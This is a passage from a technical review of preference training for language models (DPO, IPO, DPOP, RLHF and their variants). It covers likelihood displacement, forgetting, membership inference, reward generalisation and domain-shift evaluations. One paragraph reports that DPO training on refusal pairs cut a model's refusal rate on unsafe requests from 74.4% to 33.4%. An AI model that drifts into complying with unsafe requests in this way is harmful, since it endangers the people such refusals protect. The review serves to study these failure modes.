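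### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the example about the sky, the DPO loss could fall even as the preferred answer lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They studied it using a single prompt, to which the model had to reply with one token saying whether it agreed with a statement. After an epoch of SFT, they used DPO to train the model to prefer one token over another.

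Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the average probability of "No" over ten prompts from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

Their explanation is based on how a language model chooses a token. The model represents the text so far as a vector, its internal state, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the state, the more probable the token. DPO raises the probability of "No" relative to "Never" by moving the state in the direction from the "Never" vector to the "No" vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also becomes more probable.

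Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Going from "Never" to "No" means going to the right, which is also where "Yes" is. If training pushes the state 2 units to the right, each token's score changes by twice its position:

| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability before | 10% | 85% | 5% |
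| Change in score | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Probability after | 0.4% | 24% | 76% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen about sevenfold, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.60 at a beta of 0.1. The loss has improved even though the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

This is the same arrangement as the three answers on a line in the theoretical work by Song and colleagues, except that the unseen answer at the far end is the worst one here instead of the best.

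The same thing can happen with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a set of such requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

They derived a score for predicting which pairs will do this. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

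$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The pairs with the highest scores contributed most to the displacement, and other measures of similarity didn't pick them out as well.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) followed the process over a much longer run, using a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the data. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen answers. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the slope of the loss, which is steeper for the rejected answer than for the preferred one by the ratio of their probabilities. If the preferred answer has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 0.1%, the slope is 500 times steeper for the rejected answer. This probably overstates the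 imbalance, because the slopes are equal when measured against log-probability. Yan and colleagues also suggest that the two answers tend to share tokens and patterns, so making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. This explanation is more convincing and fits the CHES results, although the single-token experiments show that displacement doesn't require shared tokens.

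As the theory suggested, a model can improve even as the preferred answers become less likely. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate rose at first while this happened, and declined only later. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has usually had SFT on those answers, so almost any change from it will make them less likely.

### Losing skills learned during SFT

Preference data usually cover only some of what a model can do. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, tested what happens to the rest. They used SFT to train Mistral-7B either to choose a sensible continuation of a short passage (measured by HellaSwag) or to solve mathematics problems (measured by GSM8K for school word problems and MATH for competition problems). They then trained the models for one epoch on the HH-RLHF dialogue preferences,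 which have little to do with either skill.

| Benchmark | After SFT | Then DPO | Then IPO | Then MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

DPO and IPO both lowered all three scores. MPO, the method Jiang and colleagues proposed, mostly avoided these drops, but it continues to train on the SFT examples alongside the preference pairs. DPO might also have maintained its scores if it had been trained on the same examples.

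The losses also seem to depend on what the SFT stage had taught. Another experiment used HH-RLHF's preferred answers for SFT and then applied DPO. HellaSwag rose from 77.3% to 82.0%, and the average over a broad set of benchmarks rose from 58.3% to 62.0%. DPO apparently weakened skills that SFT had just improved, without doing general damage. The results also don't show that DPO causes more forgetting than SFT would, because nobody gave the mathematics model a second round of SFT on the dialogue data, which might have lowered its scores just as much.

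### Telling which pairs a model trained on

An overfitted model treats its training data differently from new data, which an outsider may be able to detect with a membership inference attack. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tried this attack on models from the GPT-2 family up to Mistral-7B, after DPO and after PPO. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, they calculated the ratio of each answer's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the reference model, then subtracted the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. A large difference suggested that the pair was in the training data.

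Each result is an AUROC, the chance that a random training pair gets a higher score than a random new pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B scored 0.93 after DPO, 0.52 after PPO and 0.55 after SFT alone. Across all seven models in this comparison, DPO scored at least 0.90 and PPO at most 0.54.

On a second dataset, where the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the gap almost vanished for the larger models. The AUROC after DPO was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 but 0.56 for Mistral-7B and 0.50 for OpenLLaMA-7B. Mistral-7B distinguished preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of an epoch. Feng and colleagues think that large models generalise so well on easy tasks that training pairs become hard to distinguish from unseen ones.

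The Stack Exchange result is strong evidence that DPO fits its training pairs more closely than it fits new ones. But it does not compare the methods evenly, because the attack measures nearly the same quantity that DPO trains the model to increase. In RLHF, only the reward model learns from the pairs, and the attack examined only the language model, so it would have missed any memorising by the reward model. SFT never uses the rejected answer.

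Although the DPO model fit the pairs closely, its answers on Stack Exchange scored much closer to PPO's than to SFT's. A reward model gave them an average score of −1.04, compared with −0.77 for PPO and −1.95 for SFT, where higher is better.

### Stable runs and stable results

People who call DPO stable may mean that its training runs rarely collapse, or that its results hold up with longer training or different settings. The evidence is much better for the first claim.

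DPO has no value network to go wrong, whereas PPO is sensitive to batch size and can give different results with different random seeds. But a DPO run can still go badly even when its reward margin and ranking accuracy look healthy. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Both measures rose, as they should, but the log-probability of the preferred answers dropped considerably.

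Chen and colleagues found DPO and similar losses "extremely sensitive to learning rates" and tried eight values. The *THaLLE* team had to change DPO's settings substantially from one model to another, and DPO still did little for Qwen2. These results are hard to reconcile with the original DPO paper's claim that the method needs virtually no tuning.

Longer training still carries risks in more recent work. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes overfitting as a common problem with DPO and one that affected its own method. He and colleagues also used DPO in the 2026 run where the win rate peaked and then fell. Zephyr remains a counterexample because it trained well for three epochs, but the benefit depended on keeping the SFT stage short.

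### Which remedies help

IPO should in theory overfit less than DPO because it sets a finite target for the margin, and in the Pythia experiments it did. At the same beta, models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO and were less prone to decline.

IPO has done less well elsewhere. Hou and colleagues used preference training to produce synthetic text that resembles private data on people's devices. Llama-3-8B wrote ten samples for each prompt, and the devices scored them by similarity to the private text, with noise added to protect privacy. The researchers then trained Llama on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring samples. To judge the result, they trained a small model on the synthetic text and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. Its accuracy was 68.6% with DPO and 67.1% with IPO, and they concluded that IPO did not seem to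 fix the overfitting. This is one comparison on an unusual task, and the 1.5-point gap could have other causes, but it shows that the theoretical fix can fail in practice.

One likely reason is that IPO controls only the margin. If the log-probabilities of both answers fall by 20, the margin stays the same and so does the IPO loss. Jiang and colleagues make this objection, and their results fit it: performance fell slightly less with IPO than with DPO on HellaSwag, and slightly more on mathematics. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO in their single-token experiments.

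**DPOP**, short for DPO-Positive, addresses displacement directly. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), its developers were responding to cases where DPO lost accuracy on pairs that differ by only small edits. DPOP subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

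In the example about the sky, the margin could widen to 1 with answer A rising from −40 to −38 or falling to −43, and the DPO loss was 0.31 in both cases. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the loss stays at 0.31 in the first case because A has gained probability. In the second, A's log-probability has fallen by 3, so the penalty is 1.5, the margin becomes −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97, which is higher than the 0.69 at the start of training.

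The penalty works as intended, but it can remove most of the benefit of DPO. Chen and colleagues compared several losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges responses to general instructions. They also tried a milder version of the penalty, which applies only after the preferred answer has lost a set amount of log-probability, the "budget".

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | Mistral-7B win rate |
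|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.6% | 25.0% |
| DPO | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| IPO | 71.3% | 65.5% |
| DPO with a budget | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| DPOP | 54.2% | 41.3% |

All the trained models in the table learned from the same prompts, and the researchers tuned the settings for each loss. As in the Pythia experiments, win rates rose while the preferred answers lost a little probability, then fell once those answers had lost too much. DPOP prevents even the small drop in probability that is useful. The budget allows that drop, but the gain over ordinary DPO is too small to mean much. Its main advantage over DPO was reaching about the same quality with a smaller drop.

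**Choosing better pairs** may help more than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term. Hou and colleagues also found that the choice of rejected sample mattered more than the choice between DPO and IPO. Accuracy was 68.6% when they rejected the fifth-best of the ten samples and 66.4% when they rejected the worst. This is slightly at odds with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct answers, although two samples can have very different scores and still be similar in the model's internal representations.

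The win rate rises before it falls, so a larger beta can prevent the improvement as well as the decline. It can also make a model rely more on length. In the Pythia experiments, the length of an answer accounted for more of its implicit reward in the models that stayed closest to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first, and labellers often prefer longer answers. Penalising length directly did not stop the over-optimisation.

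Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but developers can't use the DPO loss or ranking accuracy to decide when to stop, because neither was strongly related to the win rate in the Pythia experiments. There is also no standard number of epochs. Some Pythia runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch, while Zephyr was at its best after three. Developers have to generate answers from several checkpoints and judge their quality. Hou and colleagues did something similar when they trained for two epochs in each round and kept the checkpoint whose synthetic text most resembled a validation set.

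## How well DPO's implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers

Researchers can test what DPO has learned by counting how often its implicit reward ranks new pairs of answers correctly, which doesn't require the model to generate any text. Random guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly.

Studies usually compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model that starts from the same language model and learns from the same preference pairs. The two differ only in how they score an answer. The explicit model uses the network's internal state at the end of the answer, while the implicit reward uses the probability of each token.

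### Pairs from other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, on conversations from the voting site Chatbot Arena, or on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged answers from several models. They tested each trained model on held-out preference pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries and answers to questions researched on the web. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

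Averaging their results over the nine combinations of model and training set gives:

| Reward | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-domain experiments, about what chance would produce, and in over 90% of the out-of-domain ones. Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward to be 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most. Both kinds of reward lost more than 10 points of accuracy on unfamiliar data, so the change of dataset affected accuracy much more than the choice of reward did.

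In-domain held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward would generalise better. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model in-domain (75.3% vs 71.7%) but less accurate out-of-domain (66.3% vs 68.3%).

New datasets usually differ in both their prompts and their kinds of answer, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward did worse in both cases.

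Gemma-2B was an exception when trained on the Arena conversations. Its implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit model on UltraFeedback, and 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. With the other two training sets, the explicit model scored 6 or 7 points higher on RewardBench.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, found a larger gap. It tests whether reward models adjust to what a user wants. For each task, the researchers collected four answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits one prompt, and an explanation for a workshop with teenagers suits another. Of two versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, the explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the implicit reward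 of the DPO version ranked 55.4% correctly. When the task was to pick the best of all four answers, the figures were 39.3% and 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

### Why the exact words matter

The two methods generalise differently even though they are very similar. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this is because the implicit reward depends too much on the particular tokens in an answer.

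Suppose that training raises the reward of "air scatters blue light" as an answer to the question about the sky, and that the model later has to score "the atmosphere deflects short wavelengths". If the network's internal states stay fixed, one training step changes the explicit reward of a new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_y,\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

where $h_y$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal states at the end of the new answer, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so the new answer's reward rises too, even though it has hardly a word in common with the old one.

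DPO's implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which sum to one at each position, so making "scatters" more likely can make a similar word such as "deflects" less likely. Training can therefore lower the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred answer and raise it for a paraphrase of the rejected one.

Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for single-token answers, again with fixed internal states. Training then changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the data. Two tokens absent from the data keep the same relative odds as in the reference model, so their implicit rewards stay equal and accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their internal states are informative.

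The researchers tested the idea by training four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it. The preferred answers were stock phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were similar phrases such as "My judgement: no". The explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked these perfectly, including on new statements. The researchers then changed the wording, for instance to "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only 2% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

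This was an artificially narrow test, with 80 training prompts and four phrases on each side. The effect was smaller in a more realistic experiment, which used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
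| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on both the original and reworded versions of UltraFeedback, although rewording lowered its accuracy by 9 points and the implicit reward's by only 4. Razin and colleagues think the implicit reward was less accurate even on the original wording because held-out answers, like the reworded ones, express familiar kinds of content in new words.

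Tests with Llama-3.1-8B also ruled out two simpler causes. The difference remained when the reference model was removed from the implicit reward, and when the explicit reward model could use the internal states from the whole answer.

The last row of the table goes against the idea that implicit rewards generally generalise worse. After training on chat, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher than the explicit one on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found the reverse with Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, where the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the implicit reward 71.7%. They used about 100,000 training samples instead of 2,000, and different models and numbers of epochs, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement. There is good evidence for explicit rewards when the subject is familiar and the wording is new, but the results are mixed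 when the subject changes.

### Checking without being able to write

Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF has an advantage because checking an answer is easier than producing one. This suggests another reason why implicit rewards might rank answers badly. A DPO model uses the same probabilities to produce answers and to check them, so perhaps it can't learn to check answers until it has learned to produce them.

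Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a ten-point network once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. But the same model never produced a valid route when asked for one, even for the networks it had trained on.

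A model can score correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

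This rules out the need to write answers as the reason for poor ranking, at least on this puzzle. Swamy and colleagues were instead explaining the quality of the summaries that trained models write, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still affect that quality.

### Ranking by probability alone

DPO doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer ends up more likely than the rejected one, as Yang and colleagues pointed out. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often the preferred answer is more likely. They consider this measure more relevant in practice than the implicit reward's accuracy, because users receive answers sampled from the trained model.

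Most of the open models tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. Zephyr scored 42% on one of these, AlpacaFarm. A model that optimised the DPO objective perfectly would typically have scored an estimated 99%. Length accounts for part of the shortfall, since preferred answers are often longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Adjusting for length raised Zephyr's score to 54%.

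Zephyr's developers reported that the model ranked its training pairs perfectly after one epoch of DPO. The two results are compatible because the developers ranked the pairs by implicit reward, which measures only the change from the reference model.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the ranking by probability while training Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. By the time the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

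They also worked out how low the loss on a pair must go before the model ranks the preferred answer higher. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the two answers become equally likely when the loss reaches $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example about the sky, $c$ was 2 and beta was 0.1, so the loss only had to fall from 0.69 to 0.60. If $c$ had been 30, which is quite possible with long answers, the loss would have had to fall to 0.05.

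These results don't favour RLHF over DPO. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40% on AlpacaFarm, about the same as the DPO models. SFT on the preferred answers didn't significantly improve the ranking either.

### From ranking to writing

A model that ranks answers badly may still write good ones. Zephyr gave the dispreferred answer the higher probability in most AlpacaFarm pairs, but DPO had clearly improved its answers on MT-Bench. Conversely, the Pythia model could recognise valid routes but couldn't write one.

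Even within one training run, a model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them. In the Pythia-2.8B run, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its starting point. Further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The win rate also fell later in He and colleagues' run with the implicit reward. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a similar mismatch can occur without noisy labels, using examples with known Bradley–Terry preferences in which the model with the lower DPO loss has the lower win rate. When He and colleagues trained on growing shares of HH-RLHF, ranking accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate continued to improve.

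The quality of the ranking matters most when developers use the reward to label new training data, as in iterative DPO. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tried both kinds of reward to rank the answers. They first trained Gemma-2B with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. In each later round, the model wrote eight answers to every prompt, and they trained it on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. They measured its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

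| Reward used for labelling | After ordinary DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward added nearly 4 points and the implicit reward about 1. This is the most direct evidence that better ranking leads to better answers, though it comes from one small model and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

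He and colleagues had less success using the implicit reward as a labeller. They sampled pairs of fresh answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during training and compared the implicit reward's choices with GPT-5.2's. The two agreed on 60% of pairs after a fifth of an epoch and on only 55% by the end. Two answers from the same model are often close in quality, so a good explicit reward model might also have ranked them poorly. But after an extra round of DPO on pairs labelled by the implicit reward, the win rate against the SFT model fell from 84.9% to 82.9%, even though a separate reward model scored the new answers slightly higher. They didn't try the same extra round with an explicit reward, so the additional training, rather than the labels, could have caused the drop.

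## Early tests on new kinds of input

A more direct test of generalisation is to give a model a new kind of prompt and judge what it writes. Two studies from 2023 did this, and most later claims about generalisation are based on them. The DPO paper compared DPO with PPO, and Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with SFT.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Both studies borrowed a test from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Paid raters scored the news summaries out of 7. RLHF models scored significantly higher than SFT models, and the largest RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

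The dataset's own news summaries were a weak baseline, because raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The Reddit-trained RLHF models also wrote summaries about half as long as those from models trained on news. Stiennon and colleagues thought this made direct comparisons difficult, so they used scores instead. The 2023 studies still counted how often a model's summary beat the reference.

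Rafailov and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, after SFT on Reddit summaries. They trained one version with DPO and another with PPO, using the human preferences that Stiennon's team had collected, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. They tested at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

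| Method | Reddit, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO had a higher win rate than PPO on news and, at temperature 0, a smaller generalisation gap (25 points against 31). It did this without the extra unlabelled Reddit posts that PPO trained on.

One task and one PPO model are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The results at the two temperatures don't count as separate tests, because the same two models produced both sets of summaries.

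GPT-4's reliability as a judge is a further worry. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO summaries of Reddit posts directly, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when it was asked only which summary was better, and 54% when concision was also a criterion, so the wording of the prompt changed the winner. The team sensibly chose the second prompt, which gave results closer to human opinion, but they had no human ratings of the news summaries to check it against.

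Another team later repeated the test in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), using Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge, and got the opposite order. Averaged over three training runs, PPO won 62.3% of comparisons on Reddit and DPO 52.6%. On news, PPO won 8.5% and DPO 6.0%. The difference on news is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support an advantage for DPO. DPO still had the smaller generalisation gap, a drop of 47 points against PPO's 54, but only because its win rate on Reddit was lower to begin with.

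PPO's results vary widely between teams. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), a PPO model won only 41% of comparisons with a DPO model on Reddit posts. It also won only 41% against an SFT model, which suggests that the PPO run went badly. In both studies that tested models on news, the method that did better on Reddit also did better on news. The news scores may therefore reflect how well each team trained its models more than how well each method generalises.

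### RLHF against SFT

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the same Reddit data. They chose the learning rates using only Reddit posts, as a developer with no news data would have to do. For a second task, in which models follow general instructions, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, also based on LLaMA-7B.

The researchers tested the instruction models on two out-of-domain datasets. AlpacaEval collects prompts from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, which the researchers made for the study, contains prompts that require several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and each response to an instruction with one from an older OpenAI model.

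They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes 16 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If this did as well as RLHF, the benefit would seem to come from the reward model rather than from PPO. Best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute to use because the model must write N answers to every prompt.

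Best-of-16 also stays close to the SFT model, because it can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the SFT model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives about 1.8 for 16 answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this can overstate the true figure. In the Pythia experiments with the Reddit data, the divergence was about 16 for PPO and 37 for DPO.

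| Change of input | Order on the new inputs | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Training-style instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Training-style instructions to Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Clearly smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or new. As with DPO, some of the advantage over SFT may come from extra data, in this case about 64,000 human comparisons used to train the summarisers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in 2020, when they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of extra example summaries for SFT.

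The gap favoured RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs become less familiar, which would help explain why RLHF models do so well with real users. This is plausible, but the evidence is one test set and one trained model per method. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which may help on prompts with several parts.

Similar gaps can hide a difference, so the researchers also compared the models' answers with each other instead of with a reference. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were both about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. This is modest evidence that both methods generalised better than SFT even on AlpacaEval.

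The size of RLHF's lead in the summarisation result depends on using GPT-4 as the judge. To check GPT-4's judgements, two people each compared 25 summaries from each model with the references. On news, GPT-4 gave RLHF a win rate of 24% and SFT 8%, while the human judges gave both models 30%. This sample is too small to show that the models were equally good, and Stiennon's larger human study found RLHF better on news.

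Further experiments used OPT, an older family of open models, and divided the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum to create milder shifts in input. With the largest model (6.7 billion parameters), best-of-N again beat RLHF, which beat SFT, on both familiar and new kinds of post. Another reward model trained on the same kind of preferences scored the outputs, so the scores may be biased towards the two methods that used a reward model.

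### How the reward model coped with news

In the summarisation test, performance fell about as much for best-of-16 as for SFT when the input changed to news. Best-of-16 can fail because the SFT model writes 16 poor summaries or because the reward model picks the wrong one. If both models had become worse on news, performance should have fallen more for best-of-16 than for SFT.

The reward model seems to have stayed accurate on news summaries. It matched human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, but human raters also agreed with each other less often on news (about 66% of pairs, compared with about 70% for Reddit).

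These agreement rates limit how accurate any reward model can be. If each rater picks the more popular summary with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A perfect reward model always picks the more popular summary, so it agrees with any one rater with probability $p$. An agreement rate of 70% gives a $p$ of about 82%, and 66% gives about 78%. The reward model was therefore 6 or 7 points below the maximum on both kinds of text.

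Kirk and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the SFT model. Best-of-N is a good choice when the reward model generalises well, but it can only choose from the SFT model's outputs. Later tests by Lin and colleagues showed that reward models don't always transfer this easily.

### Less varied answers

RLHF's higher scores came at a cost. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were much more alike than the SFT model's. They used three measures of diversity, averaged over 500 posts:

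- **Distinct n-grams** measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the score is the share of runs of one to five tokens that are different, with a correction for length.
- **Sentence-BERT diversity** measures variety in meaning. A network turns each summary into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
- **NLI diversity** measures logical variety. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the score rises with contradictions and falls with implications.

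For example, "She is nervous about a first date" and "Her first evening out with him worries her" mean nearly the same thing in different words. "They met at a festival" and "They have never met" share some words but contradict each other.

RLHF greatly reduced the first two scores for LLaMA and left the third about the same. For the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the score for distinct n-grams was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06, so the RLHF model wrote almost the same summary every time. Its score for variety in meaning was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the SFT model.

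Kirk and colleagues also measured how much summaries varied across different posts, using one summary per post. By this measure, the RLHF version of LLaMA was only slightly less varied than the SFT version. The loss of variety therefore matters most to people who want several answers to one prompt, such as ideas for a story or attacks for testing a model's safety. It may not matter to someone who wants one good summary.

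In tests of KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0, stronger penalties reduced the diversity of outputs for a given post and generally lowered the win rate too. Stronger penalties should have increased diversity, because the SFT model is more varied and a large enough penalty should in theory leave it unchanged. The most likely explanation is that PPO did not reach the optimum of its objective, so the result may apply to this training setup more than to KL penalties in general.

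### How people came to read the result

Kirk and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract than in their discussion. In the abstract, they write that RLHF "generalises better than SFT to new inputs", especially when the inputs are very different from the training data. Their conference slides shorten this to "Strong Generalisation" for RLHF and "Weak Generalisation" for SFT. In the discussion, however, they describe the results as "mixed" on measures that adjust for in-domain performance, with RLHF about level with SFT or slightly worse on the easier changes of input. By January 2026, Li and colleagues had presented their theoretical bound as support for generalisation that researchers had already observed after RLHF.

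PPO was the only preference-training algorithm in the study, so the result isn't evidence that preference-based training in general, including DPO, generalises better than SFT, although it is commonly misread that way. DPO differs enough from PPO that the result may not carry over. The DPO paper reported no SFT score on news, so the first comparison of DPO with SFT on this change of domain came in 2026, when Karouzos and colleagues tested the same change with a wider range of training objectives.

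## Training objectives compared under a change of domain

Karouzos and colleagues trained two open base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT and five kinds of preference training: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. Each model learned preferences in one domain and answered prompts from another. The three changes of domain were from Reddit posts to news articles, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

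### How the study worked

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation) doesn't need pairs. Each answer has its own label, desirable or undesirable, and a score

$$s = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

where $z_0$ is the model's average KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is $1-\sigma(s)$ for a desirable answer and $1-\sigma(-s)$ for an undesirable one. In the example about the sky, the DPO loss was the same whether answer A gained or lost probability. With a $z_0$ of 1, KTO's total loss on the two answers is 0.76 if A gains and 0.80 if it loses, so KTO slightly favours the first outcome.

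**ORPO** (Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation) has no reference model. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\right), \qquad o(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

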